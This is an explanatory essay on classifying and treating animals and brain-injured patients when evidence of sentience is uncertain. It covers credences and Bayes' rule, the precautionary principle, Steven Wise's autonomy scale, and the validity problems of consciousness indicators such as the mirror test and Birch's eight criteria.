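# Deciding how to treat a being when the evidence about its mind is incomplete, mismeasured or confounded

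## Why treatment depends on uncertain facts about minds, and where the uncertainty comes from

A legislature that writes an animal welfare law has to decide which animals the law covers. Crabs are a hard case because fishers, wholesalers and cooks handle them in huge numbers, often alive, and biologists disagree about whether they can feel anything. In 2021 the British Parliament considered a bill to set up a committee that would examine how government policy affects the welfare of sentient animals. The first version covered only vertebrates. After an independent review of the evidence, the government added crabs, lobsters and their relatives, along with octopuses and squid, and the bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Nobody had proved that crabs feel pain, but waiting for proof would also have been a decision about how to treat them, because it would have left them out of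 the law.

In law, medicine and ethics, how a being is treated depends on facts about its mind, and for many beings those facts are hard to establish. The fact in question is usually sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Consciousness is broader and includes any subjective experience. A creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient. Most of the difficult cases are animals, and many of the others are patients who do not respond after a brain injury.

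Classification means placing a being in a category on which its treatment depends. The most basic division in law is between persons, who can hold rights, and things, which people can own, sell and destroy. Most legal systems class animals as things, though welfare statutes limit what owners may do to some of them. In medicine, a diagnosis can likewise affect how a patient is treated. If doctors judge that a patient who lies with open eyes and obeys no commands has no awareness, they may give less pain relief and less rehabilitation, and the family will consider that judgement when deciding about life support. On a common view in ethics, we can wrong a being only if things can go well or badly for it from its own point of view, so its classification determines whether it counts morally at all.

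These categories have hard edges. A crab is inside the statute or outside it, while the evidence about crabs comes in degrees.

### Evidence, credence and two kinds of error

Nobody can observe another creature's pain directly, so researchers look for markers, which are observable traits or behaviours that they take as evidence of sentience or consciousness. Markers include nerve cells that respond to injury and an animal's habit of tending its wounds. A marker can make sentience more likely without proving it. Researchers can express how likely they think sentience is as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that crabs are sentient must have a credence of 0.7 that they are not.

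Regulators of chemical hazards have long argued over whether numbers of this sort help. In 1991 guidance on polluted sites, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned its staff that putting figures on uncertainty takes too much data and can create a false sense of certainty. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), by a National Research Council committee of American scientists, argued that false certainty comes from leaving the uncertainty out. The committee wanted ranges and probability distributions in place of single figures, because a regulator needs to know how likely it is that the true value would make a different action right, and a best estimate alone does not show that.

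The argument also applies to minds, though nobody can check a credence about crab pain the way toxicologists can sometimes check a forecast against later cases of disease. Stating the credence as a number still lets other people see what a decision rests on and ask what would change it.

Anyone who classifies beings on such evidence can make two kinds of error. A false negative is treating a sentient being as not sentient, as when cooks boil an animal that feels it. Treating a non-sentient being as sentient is a false positive, as when fishers pay for stunning equipment that spares no animal any pain. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A legislature that demands strong proof before it protects an animal will make few false positives but probably many false negatives.

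Courts face the same trade-off when they set a standard of proof. Theofanis Christoforou, a legal adviser at the European Commission, wrote *Settlement of Science-Based Trade Disputes in the WTO* (2000) after the dispute over European limits on hormone-treated meat. He describes the standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error between the parties, and argues that the certainty required should rise with the harm a mistake would do. He concludes that a country attacking a food-safety measure should carry a heavier burden of proof than the country defending it. An advocate for crabs could likewise argue that anyone who opposes protecting them should carry the heavier burden. But both kinds of error do harm, and the principle does not by itself settle which does more, which is often what people who disagree about crabs disagree about.

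Belief and decision are easier to keep separate when it is clear where caution enters. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) distinguishes two such points. Scientists who assess a risk may build in safety margins. Officials who manage the risk may then invoke the precautionary principle, which allows action against a possible harm before the science is complete, on conditions that include proportionality. The Commission wants officials to know what margins the scientists have already added. Without that information, they may apply caution twice. Suppose a biologist thinks the probability that crabs are sentient is 0.3 but reports 0.5 to be safe. If a minister then adds another margin, nobody can tell afterwards how much protection the evidence supported. A credence should therefore record only belief, and decision-makers should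 weigh the consequences of error when they choose how to act.

### Facts, values and vague words

One reason two legislators might vote differently on crabs is that they disagree about a factual question, such as whether a crab in boiling water is in pain. Better experiments could in principle change both their views.

Perhaps they agree on every fact about crabs and disagree about which capacity matters morally, a question no experiment on crabs will settle. One thinks sentience is enough for protection, while the other would reserve protection for beings with what the American lawyer Steven Wise called practical autonomy, meaning that the being can desire something, can act intentionally to get it, and has some sense that it is the one doing so.

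The word "sentient" may also be vague. "Bald" has no exact boundary, and a person who has counted every hair on a man's head may still be unable to say whether he is bald. If "sentient" works like that, some simple animals are borderline cases, and even a complete account of their nervous systems would not settle whether they are sentient. Philosophers dispute whether such cases can exist. Some find it hard to see how there could be a halfway point between feeling something, however faint, and feeling nothing.

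Someone with a credence of 0.3 that crabs are sentient thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they are. This does not mean that crabs are 30 per cent sentient, or that their pain matters 30 per cent as much as ours. The discussion below deals with this kind of factual uncertainty, and assumes that a law, a hospital or a moral theory has already specified which capacity matters.

### Where factual uncertainty comes from

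The European Commission traces most scientific uncertainty to five choices researchers make: which variable to study, how to measure it, which samples to draw, which models to use and what causal relationship to rely on. It also lists disputes over existing data and a lack of relevant data. The Commission was writing about health and the environment, but each item has a counterpart in the study of minds.

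- The variable chosen: a researcher who records how quickly an octopus learns to open a jar has data on problem-solving, which may tell us little about whether the octopus can suffer.
- The measurements made: a doctor who tests for awareness by asking a patient to squeeze her hand will miss a conscious patient who is paralysed.
- The samples drawn: a few dozen crabs from one beach may have to stand for thousands of species.
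- The models used: if one theory of consciousness requires a brain structure like the mammalian cortex and another requires only a certain way of processing information, the same insect can fail the first and pass the second.
- The causal relationship employed: a crab that rubs a claw after contact with acid may be in pain, or the acid may trigger a reflex that would run its course without any feeling.
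- Controversy over data: biologists who have read the same experiments on injured fish still disagree about whether fish feel pain.
- Missing data: nobody has tested most invertebrate species for any marker of pain, so a lawmaker who must classify them falls back on a default value, the number or category that applies when there are no data.

The European Commission cites nobody for its list of five sources of uncertainty, but the list matches, in the same order, a classification by Vern Walker, an American law professor. *Risk Regulation and the Faces of Uncertainty* (Walker 1998) distinguishes uncertainty about concepts, measurement, sampling, mathematical models and causes. It refers readers to his longer discussion of the same five types in *The Siren Songs of Science* (1991), which proposed a taxonomy of scientific uncertainty for decision-makers. Walker also had contacts in Brussels.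 Christoforou thanked him for comments on a draft and cited another of his papers, and Walker acknowledged in an article on American food-safety regulation that the European Commission had funded part of the research. The passage that contains the list also repeats, almost word for word and without credit, a National Research Council sentence saying that some scientists prefer to sort uncertainty into bias, randomness and true variability. This evidence is circumstantial, but the most likely explanation of the match is that the list was based on Walker's taxonomy.

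Walker's version is also more useful, because he asks which kinds of uncertainty can be quantified. Uncertainty from sampling is the easiest. If researchers draw individuals at random, so that they can calculate the probability of each possible sample, they can work out a margin of error for the whole population, but that margin means much less when the selection isn't random.

Researchers can quantify a test's reliability by repeating it and seeing how far the results scatter. Its validity, meaning whether it tracks the thing it is meant to measure, is harder to check when there is no trusted standard to compare it with. In Walker's example, a person can check a bathroom scale against an accurate hospital scale, but many instruments have no such standard, and he mentions intelligence tests as a notorious case.

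Uncertainty about which mathematical model to use can be partly measured, because an analyst can run two models on the same data and compare the answers. The National Research Council reported that the choice of model alone might change an estimate of cancer risk by a factor of 1,000 or more. Walker finds no accepted measure of uncertainty for the choice of variable, and he leaves the adequacy of a causal explanation largely to professional judgement.

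No instrument measures pain as a scale measures weight, and researchers who study minds can rarely take random samples of wild animals or brain-injured patients. Statistics is worst at handling the doubts that matter most, which are whether the behaviour has anything to do with feeling and whether something else could have produced it. A paper may give a narrow confidence interval for how often crabs rub an injured claw, but that interval does not account for uncertainty about why they rub it.

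Walker adds a further step, from a group to one of its members, that matters especially in medicine. He asks whether, if 35 per cent of people exposed to a chemical are expected to fall ill, the probability for a particular person is 0.35. The same question arises if 35 per cent of the unresponsive patients in a sound study turn out to be conscious. A doctor can take 0.35 as the probability for her patient if she knows nothing relevant that sets him apart from the group. But she probably does know something, such as the cause of his injury or the result of a scan, and she may not know how much it should change the probability.

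Walker uses "concept uncertainty" for a problem in research design, where the choice of variable limits what the researcher can conclude. This is different from the vagueness of the word "sentient" and from the moral question of which capacity should count. But a researcher's answer to the moral question can influence which variable they choose. Someone who assumes that only clever animals deserve protection will measure cleverness, and the results will then look like a finding about which animals to protect.

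### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a credence should change when new evidence arrives. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

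The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the being is sentient, divided by how probable it is if the being is not. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

In an invented example, a zoologist has a credence of 0.2 that a certain species of crab is sentient, and she tests whether injured crabs tend their wounds. She thinks that a sentient species would do this with probability 0.6 and a non-sentient species with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio for seeing it is 0.6/0.2 = 3. The crabs do tend their wounds, so her odds rise from 1/4 to 3/4 and her credence rises to 3/7, or about 0.43. If they had not, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and her odds would have fallen to 1/8 and her credence to 1/9, or about 0.11.

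She can't update her credence using the first figure, 0.6, alone. If non-sentient species tended their wounds just as often, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her credence would stay at 0.2, however striking the behaviour looked. People who argue from a marker to sentience often discuss only how well the marker fits a sentient animal, but the strength of the evidence depends at least as much on how well it fits a non-sentient one.

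She can update on several markers in turn, using each posterior as the next prior, but she must calculate the second marker's likelihood ratio given the first. Suppose the crabs also limp, and that limping alone would also have a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 twice would raise her credence to 9/13, about 0.69. But if the same reflex produces both the limping and the wound-tending, the limp adds almost no evidence once she has seen the wound-tending, and her credence should stay near 0.43.

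The result of Bayes' rule depends on the prior, which the rule does not supply. A colleague who started at a prior of 0.5 and used the same likelihood ratio for wound-tending would end at 0.75, so the two zoologists could give a parliament quite different advice about crabs after watching the same animals.

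## What an assigned number means: Steven Wise's scale of autonomy

Both zoologists knew that their numbers were credences, but a number between 0 and 1 can mean other things. In *Drawing the Line* (2002), Steven Wise gave several animals such a number, which he called an autonomy value, and used these values to argue which of the animals should have legal rights. Readers have interpreted the values differently, and Wise himself sometimes describes them inconsistently.

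Wise had practised animal law for more than twenty years and taught it at Harvard. His earlier book, *Rattling the Cage* (2000), argued that chimpanzees and bonobos should be legal persons. In *Drawing the Line*, he extended the argument to gorillas, orangutans, dolphins, elephants and parrots, and asked whether it also covered dogs and honeybees. He wanted only basic rights for them. According to Salon's review, *"Drawing the Line" by Steven M. Wise* (2002), he believed that people should not capture, confine or kill animals with rights, or make them suffer.

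### Practical autonomy and the four categories

Wise's test for practical autonomy requires desire, intentional action and a sense of self. For the third, the being need only understand, "even dimly", that it is the one wanting and trying. In *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals* (2008), Wise adds that the test presupposes consciousness and sentience, though not necessarily self-consciousness. The bar is fairly low, since he thinks a normal child meets it by the age of eight months.

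Wise chose autonomy over suffering for tactical reasons. Cupp (2007), in *A Dubious Grail*, quotes him as saying that if he were "Chief Justice of the Universe" he might make the capacity to suffer enough for rights. But he thought common-law judges treated suffering as irrelevant to basic rights, while they already valued autonomy in humans. *A Memorial Homage to Steven Wise* (2024), on the blog Dorf on Law, warns that his approach leaves cows, chickens and rats on the "thing" side of the line, and may strengthen that line even though Wise hoped to move it later.

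The scale itself came from Donald Griffin, a zoologist whom Wise called the father of cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds in a biological setting. Griffin accepted that science could not yet establish how much particular animals feel, want or know. He therefore proposed a number from 0.0 to 1.0 that rises as the answer "yes" to such questions becomes more likely. Wise divided the scale into four categories:

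- Category One runs from 0.90 to 1.0 and holds chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and dolphins. Wise thinks these animals clearly qualify for basic rights.
- Category Two is everything else above 0.50. African elephants and African grey parrots are near the top, dogs near the middle and honeybees near the bottom.
- Category Three is exactly 0.50, which Wise uses for animals that we know too little about to place, probably the great majority.
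- Category Four is everything below 0.50. These animals get no legal rights, though Wise says this does not let us treat them as we wish, especially if they can feel pain.

Cupp takes three exact values from the book: 0.59 for honeybees, 0.68 for a dog and 0.78 for an African grey parrot. Famous Trials' *Comparing Species*, a web page on measures of animal minds, gives 0.98 for chimpanzees. The other apes and the dolphins must score at least 0.90, because Wise puts them in Category One. Salon lists the animals that qualify in ascending order, with elephants first and parrots next, so the elephant's value should be between 0.70 and 0.78.

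### Where the numbers and the cut-offs come from

Wise's main rule is that we can be more confident an animal has practical autonomy the more its behaviour resembles ours and the more closely it is related to us. Chimpanzees do well on both counts. They solve complex problems, deceive one another and seem to know what others can see. A parrot is a distant relative, so the case for its autonomy has to rest on its behaviour. Matthew Scully's review, also called *Drawing the Line*, describes some of the book's evidence. Alex, the best-known African grey parrot, could name objects, shapes and colours, count up to six and ask to be taken to see a tree. Dolphins pressed levers for "yes" and "no" when researchers asked whether there was a ball in the tank.

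Wise has one rule that ties a number directly to a test result. A species that passes the mirror test, meaning its members recognise the reflection as their own, gets at least 0.90. His 2008 article names many other abilities that should raise our confidence, such as using symbols or forming mental representations, but it gives no formula for combining them, so someone who accepted everything Wise reports about Alex could reasonably give him 0.70 or 0.85.

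Wise sets two cut-offs on the scale. An animal that scores 0.90 or higher qualifies for rights on the evidence alone. An animal that scores between 0.70 and 0.90 qualifies under the precautionary principle, because Wise would have courts presume that it has practical autonomy. He writes that the parrot, at 0.78, has a claim to rights "under a moderate reading" of the principle. Reviewers who mentioned only one cut-off gave readers different ideas of his proposal. Salon reported 0.70, while Seth Stern, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't slander your parrot*, reported 0.9.

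If 0.70 is the threshold under a moderate reading of the precautionary principle, it would be higher under a weaker reading and lower under a stronger one. Without any precaution, the threshold would stay at 0.90, and neither parrots nor elephants would qualify. A reading strong enough to protect every animal above 0.50 would make dogs and honeybees legal persons.

### Probability, degree and moral weight

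A reader could take the parrot's score of 0.78 as the probability that it has practical autonomy, as its degree of practical autonomy, or as a moral weight that sets how much its interests count compared with a human's equal interests.

Most of what Wise does with the scale makes sense only if the numbers are probabilities. Griffin designed it to express likelihood, Wise writes of how "confident" we can be, and the precaution he applies is a response to doubt. The dog's value also supports this reading. According to Salon, the dog fell short at 0.68 partly because formal studies of dog intelligence are rare. A shortage of studies can limit our confidence that a dog has a sense of self without making the dog any less autonomous.

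Even if the number is a probability, we need to say more exactly what it is the probability of. Famous Trials quotes Griffin's question as whether an animal "feels or wants or acts intentionally or knows it has a self", while Wise's test joins its conditions with "and". Suppose a biologist has a credence of 0.9 that honeybees want things, 0.8 that they act intentionally if they want things, and 0.5 that they have a sense of self if they do both. Her credence that they meet all three conditions is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If a bee cannot act intentionally or have a sense of self without wanting something, her credence that they meet at least one condition is 0.9. So the same beliefs would put honeybees in Category Four on Wise's test and in Category One if we take Griffin's "or" literally.

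The number is also not a probability of sentience. If practical autonomy includes sentience, as Wise says, an animal is at least as likely to be sentient as it is to be autonomous, and may be much more likely. A chicken, for example, could feel pain without any sense that it is the one trying to escape. But in *Once More Without Feeling*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that a being could be autonomous even though nothing could go well or badly for it. If he is right, wanting and trying do not guarantee sentience, and Wise would have to add sentience to his test as a separate condition.

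Some readers took the scale to measure how autonomous an animal is. Salon describes it as running from "stimulus-response machines" at 0.0 to full autonomy at 1.0, and The Christian Science Monitor says that 1 is "equivalent to a human". Some of Wise's own wording supports this reading. In Times Higher Education, he writes that Category Two includes animals whose mental abilities are "well known and fall below the minimum". If he means the minimum for practical autonomy, the probability that these animals have it is close to zero, and they belong in Category Four. They fit in Category Two, above 0.50, only if the number measures how close they come to practical autonomy. He may have meant the minimum for Category One, which would remove the contradiction. But in his 2008 article he also moves from probability to degree, when he says that elephants and parrots probably have practical autonomy,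 "or at least come close".

That article also proposes giving animals liberties "in proportion to the degree" to which they have practical autonomy. An animal that has it would get full liberty rights, and one that only approaches it might get some of them. Wise compares this with the way courts treat people with severe mental disabilities, who may be free to move about their home or an institution but not the world at large. He presents the idea as an alternative to precaution, so proposing both is not inconsistent. But a court that adopted it would need to measure how much autonomy an animal has, and the autonomy values do not measure that. On Wise's view, for example, we can be almost certain that an eight-month-old baby has practical autonomy, even though it has far less autonomy than an adult.

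Interpreting the numbers as moral weights fits Wise's use of the scale worst. He says that chimpanzees, parrots and elephants should all be treated no worse than three-year-old children. If the numbers were weights, a chimpanzee at 0.98 should get more consideration than a parrot at 0.78.

Turning a degree into a moral weight requires a separate moral premise. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* states one such premise, that the moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for conscious states such as pain and pleasure. Suppose that an insect has a millionth of the average human's capacity and that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. Together, their interests would then count as much as those of 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the number of humans alive. Someone could accept both figures and still avoid this conclusion by rejecting the premise. Estimates of how much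 different animals can suffer or feel pleasure raise further problems, but Wise's scale doesn't measure those capacities.

### One animal at 0.6

Suppose a laboratory wants to keep a monkey in a small cage for a year as part of a medical experiment, and a judge has to decide whether to allow it. An expert witness gives the monkey a value of 0.6 on Wise's scale of autonomy.

If 0.6 is the probability that the monkey has practical autonomy, the judge must decide whether that is high enough for protection. It falls short of Wise's cut-off of 0.70, but it would be enough under a rule that protects any animal more likely than not to have autonomy. Under either rule, she would not give the monkey 60 per cent of a right, just as a jury that is 60 per cent sure a man stole a car does not send him to prison for 60 per cent of the usual term. She might also ask for another study, because the monkey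 either has practical autonomy or does not, and better evidence could push the probability towards 0 or 1.

If 0.6 is the monkey's degree of autonomy, and the witness is sure of it, precaution doesn't apply because there is no doubt. Under Wise's proportional scheme, the monkey would get part of the liberty of a fully qualified animal. The judge might order a large enclosure with other monkeys but refuse to stop the experiment.

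If 0.6 is a moral weight, the monkey has no right that holds regardless of the benefit, so she has to compare harms and benefits. If the year in the cage would do the monkey 10 units of harm, and each unit counts 0.6 times as much as a unit of harm to a human, the total counts as 6. She should then allow the experiment if it would spare patients 8 units of harm, and forbid it if it would spare them only 5.

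People can easily confuse a probability with a weight, because someone maximising expected value might multiply the harm by 0.6 in either case. Both can also apply at once. If there is a 0.6 probability that the monkey's interests count at all, and they would count 0.6 as much as a human's if they did, their expected weight is 0.36. If a witness gives a single 0.6 without explaining it, the judge cannot calculate the expected weight.

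### The objection of false precision

Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, opposes legal personhood for animals and disclosed research grants from the National Association for Biomedical Research. He argues that Wise's scale gives "a sense of clarity where clarity is not possible". Wise calls consciousness the "bedrock" of practical autonomy but admits that scientists and philosophers cannot agree on what it is. His survey of ten theories is subtitled "Nobody Has a Clue". Cupp finds it strange to go from there to values with two decimal places. He predicts that the scale will fail to impress most courts and may help opponents of animal rights by showing how unsettled the evidence is. When the book came out, the Christian Science Monitor had also questioned the decimals, asking why a honeybee should get 0.59 and not 0.58 or 0.6.

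Cupp describes the values as probabilities in one place and as "precise gradations of consciousness and practical autonomy" in another. His objection is stronger against gradations, because nobody has a unit for measuring a bee's autonomy to the nearest hundredth. A probability needs no such unit because it measures how confident someone is, although hardly anyone can tell confidence of 0.58 from 0.59.

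A defender of Wise could reply that his numbers make the vague precautionary principle definite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that official versions of the principle raise the question of how plausible a threat must be before anyone has to act on it. Wise sets that threshold at 0.70. A critic can then say that 0.70 is too low, or accept it and argue that Alex deserves only 0.6. If Wise had said only that the evidence was good for parrots and somewhat weaker for dogs, it would have been hard to tell whether the critic disagreed with the threshold or with the score.

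With numbers, readers can also check how much the result depends on the values assigned. If the values are credences, Bayes' rule gives the likelihood ratio that new evidence would need to move each animal to the 0.70 line.

| Animal | Wise's value | Qualifies at 0.90? | Qualifies above 0.70? | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.98 | Yes | Yes | 0.05 |
| African grey parrot | 0.78 | No | Yes | 0.66 |
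| Dog | 0.68 | No | No | 1.10 |
| Honeybee | 0.59 | No | No | 1.62 |

The dog would just qualify as a legal person if researchers observed a behaviour that autonomous dogs would show 55 per cent of the time and other dogs 50 per cent of the time. Wise wrote that it wouldn't take much to push dogs to 0.70. The chimpanzee would fall below 0.70 only if researchers found something about twenty times more probable in an animal without practical autonomy than in one with it.

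Cupp is right about the second decimal place, and it matters for dogs. If each value could be off by 0.05, the dog could fall on either side of the line, while the parrot would stay above it. With a margin of 0.10, the parrot would be in doubt too. Wise would have done better to give ranges. But Cupp's objection does not show that the evidence is as weak for chimpanzees as for honeybees. A court that treats every animal as a thing has also drawn a line, and it does not have to say how much evidence would move it.

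The reply shows that stating numbers is useful, but not that Wise's numbers are right. The table starts from his values and shows only what small changes to them would do, and some errors could be much larger than 0.05 or 0.10. Wise gives at least 0.90 to any species that passes the mirror test, so a single experiment could move an animal from Category Two to Category One. If the test does not detect a sense of self, the value could be badly wrong, however carefully it was rounded.

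## Poor measurement: does the test track the mental state?

In a common version of the mirror test, researchers dab paint on an animal's forehead and watch whether it touches the paint when it sees its reflection. If the same apes pass when retested, and two observers agree that they passed, the test is reliable. It is a valid test for a sense of self only if an animal needs one to pass. An ape might pass by working out that the reflection moves whenever its own body does, without any further idea of itself. A dog with a sense of self might fail because it recognises individuals by smell.

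Repeating a test makes the result more reliable, because random errors tend to cancel out, but not more valid. One example is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, the standard bedside examination for patients with severe brain injuries. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) describes it as highly reliable, both between examiners and between repeated examinations. But it relies partly on simple commands, which a conscious but paralysed patient will fail to follow every time, whoever the examiner is.

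### Why nobody can check a test of consciousness directly

A person can check Walker's bathroom scale against an accurate one, but nobody has an accurate measure of consciousness to check other measures against. *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (Browning and Veit, 2020) explains why. To validate an indicator, researchers would have to show that it is present in conscious beings and absent in beings that aren't conscious. Healthy, awake people can serve as the conscious beings, but to identify beings that aren't conscious, researchers would already need an indicator they trust.

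Human volunteers can say what they experience, but researchers have no independent way to check their reports. People sometimes claim to be conscious of something and then cannot give any details. They may also have an experience and forget it before anyone asks. Most animals cannot report anything, although researchers have trained a few to press buttons or levers.

Researchers have to assume some connection between the indicator and the hidden mental state. *Consciousness at sea* (Mikhalevich, 2025) describes a hopeful comparison with temperature, taken from the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Scientists once had neither a settled concept of temperature nor a trusted thermometer. They improved the two together, using rough measurements to refine the concept and the refined concept to build better thermometers. Consciousness research might progress in the same way, but thermometer makers could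 test their instruments on anything hot or cold, while consciousness researchers have detailed reports only from humans.

### From human experiments to other beings

Most current tests start from an experiment on humans. In trace conditioning, a volunteer hears a tone and, after a short gap, feels a puff of air in her eye. After enough repetitions, she blinks at the tone. If researchers keep volunteers unaware of the signal, by presenting it very briefly or hiding it behind another stimulus, the volunteers do not learn the connection. Some researchers conclude that this kind of learning requires consciousness, and that an animal capable of it is probably conscious.

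Browning and Veit object that the experiment compares two kinds of processing in conscious people. They call a process unconscious if it happens outside awareness in a conscious being, and nonconscious if it happens in a being that has no consciousness. The experiment may show that unconscious processes in a human brain can't produce trace conditioning, but it doesn't show that a nonconscious animal couldn't do it some other way. They call this the indicator validity problem.

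They compare it to looking for signs of life by studying living and dead organisms. Dead organisms decompose and living ones don't, but someone who took the absence of decomposition as a sign of life would have to conclude that rocks are alive.

Assuming that a behaviour requires consciousness in other beings only if it does in humans can make researchers too generous or too strict. An insect or a machine might do unconsciously what humans can do only consciously, so a test based on humans would give a false positive. People also do some complicated things unconsciously that they could never do if they had no consciousness at all. A driver may arrive home with no memory of the journey, but she had to pay attention when she was learning to drive. A biologist who dismissed complex behaviour as evidence of consciousness in animals, because humans can do similar things unconsciously, might therefore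 overlook a conscious animal.

Even if researchers found an indicator that separated conscious humans from nonconscious ones, they would still need a reason to trust it in crabs. Browning and Veit call this the extrapolation problem. The reason they offer is that animals share ancestors with us, and many have similar senses, nerves and hormones. That is a good reason to trust the indicator in monkeys but a weaker one in crabs. Machines have no such history or anatomy, so Browning and Veit conclude that none of the indicators developed in humans can yet justify a claim about machine consciousness.

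Both problems affect the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The indicator validity problem makes us unsure of the denominator, which is how often a being without consciousness would pass the test. Applying the test to a distant species also makes us less sure of the numerator, which is how often a conscious being would pass, because a conscious crab might not do what a conscious human does.

Browning and Veit add that even a valid test of consciousness might not be a test of sentience, which is what matters when deciding whether crabs need protection from pain.

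### When several indicators agree

Browning (2023), in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, proposes a four-step procedure for validating indicators of a state that nobody can observe. She illustrates it with an experiment on goats by Elodie Briefer and colleagues.

1. Researchers make a plausible assumption about something that affects how the animal feels. For example, they assume that a goat feels worse when it can see food but cannot reach it.
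2. They change that condition and look for an effect, such as a change in heart rate, ear position or calls.
3. They repeat the test with a different assumption, for instance that isolation from other goats also feels bad. If the ears move in the same way both times, it is more likely that ear position tracks how the goat feels.
4. They use ear position to test other indicators.

Most of the support comes from the third step. If the researchers are wrong about food, they may still be right about isolation, and two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce the same result. Browning insists that the tests must not share any doubtful assumption.

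Her method is a good way to find out how a goat feels, but it assumes that goats feel something. A goat that had evolved to seek food and company but had no feelings might show the same changes in heart rate and posture. Agreement among the indicators would then show that they had a common cause, which could be a state of alarm that the goat doesn't experience. So the method is much less useful for crabs, because the dispute about them is whether they have feelings at all.

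Browning and Veit recommend combining several lines of evidence to detect consciousness, provided that the assumptions behind them are independent. They object that almost all current indicators depend on the same contrast between conscious and unconscious processing in humans, so agreement among them gives no further assurance. That conclusion is slightly too strong, as an invented example shows.

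Suppose a zoologist has a credence of 0.2 that a species of crab is sentient, and studies several abilities that each occur in 80 per cent of sentient species. She has a credence of 0.5 in the assumption that these abilities are hard to achieve without feeling. Each ability occurs in only 20 per cent of non-sentient species if the assumption is true, but in 80 per cent if it is false.

Finding one ability has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, where 0.5 is the average of 0.2 and 0.8, so her credence in crab sentience rises to 0.29. For three abilities, the numerator is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the denominator is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, which is 0.26. The ratio is 1.97, and her credence rises to only 0.33. However many abilities she adds, the ratio never reaches 2, because there is still an even chance that her one assumption is wrong, in which case the abilities are no evidence of sentience.

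If each ability had its own assumption, and these assumptions were independently right or wrong, three abilities would have a combined ratio of 1.6³, or about 4.1. That would raise her credence to 0.51, and ten abilities would raise it above 0.95. Unvalidated indicators can therefore be strong evidence when they agree, but only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons.

### The eight criteria and the SPUD cases

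The best-known list of markers comes from a 2021 review that Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote with colleagues before Britain decided to protect crabs and octopuses. They set out eight criteria for sentience, focused mainly on pain, and treated an animal that clearly meets five as sentient for the purposes of welfare law.

Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, propose testing such markers on "SPUD" subjects, which presumably feel nothing: spines cut off from brains, plants and protozoa, unaware humans, and decerebrate mammals (whose higher brain has been removed or disconnected). A marker that any of these subjects shows does not by itself prove sentience. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, list the criteria and give examples of SPUD cases that meet them.

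| Criterion | What researchers look for | SPUD case that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Unconscious humans |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from different senses | Unconscious humans |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Unconscious humans |
| 4. Analgesia | Painkillers, or the body's own chemicals, change the response to harm | Unconscious humans |
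| 5. Motivational trade-offs | The animal weighs harm against reward | None named |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | The animal tends, guards or rubs an injury | Decerebrate rats |
| 7. Associative learning | The animal links harm to a neutral cue and learns new ways to avoid it | Decerebrate cats, in basic forms |
| 8. Analgesia preference | The injured animal seeks out painkillers | None named |

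Six of the eight criteria have a counterexample, and an unconscious human meets four of them at once. More complicated behaviour is not necessarily more reliable evidence. *Designing Brains for Pain*, a sceptical paper about molluscs, points out that male fruit flies can perform their courtship ritual without a head.

Fischer and colleagues defend the list by arguing that nobody who uses it claims that meeting five criteria guarantees sentience, or even makes it more likely than not. The list is meant to identify animals for which the evidence is good enough to justify some precaution, and a marker can do that even if a few non-sentient subjects also have it. In terms of Bayes' rule, a counterexample shows that the probability of finding the marker in a non-sentient subject is above zero, but the marker could still be much more likely in a sentient one.

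The human cases are also weaker counterexamples than they look. A patient under a general anaesthetic keeps her nociceptors and the pathways to her brain, and she will be able to feel pain again when she wakes. The anatomical criteria may therefore still be good evidence that a kind of animal can feel pain, though they cannot show whether an individual is feeling any at a given moment. An unconscious human is a bit like the dead organism in Browning and Veit's analogy, and comparing her with a conscious human may not show how a species that never feels anything would differ from us.

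Decerebrate rats are a more serious problem for the criterion of self-protection, because they act as if they were in pain but are assumed to feel nothing. Browning and Veit mention that the neuroscientist Björn Merker disputes that consciousness needs the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. If it does not, some decerebrate animals might be conscious. Mason and Lavery admit that not everyone shares their assumption about plants. The SPUD cases were supposed to supply the known non-conscious beings that validation requires, but researchers only assume that these beings are non-conscious.

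Counting the criteria an animal meets can also overstate the evidence. An animal cannot have pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions unless it has both the nociceptors and the regions, so any animal that meets the third criterion also meets the first two and scores three points for what is largely one discovery. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies can lead to double-counting, and they suggest giving the criteria different weights. A preference for painkillers might earn two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning only a quarter of the points. They concede that the exact weights would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could then check whether their disagreements about weights changed the decision.

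### Patients who follow commands without moving

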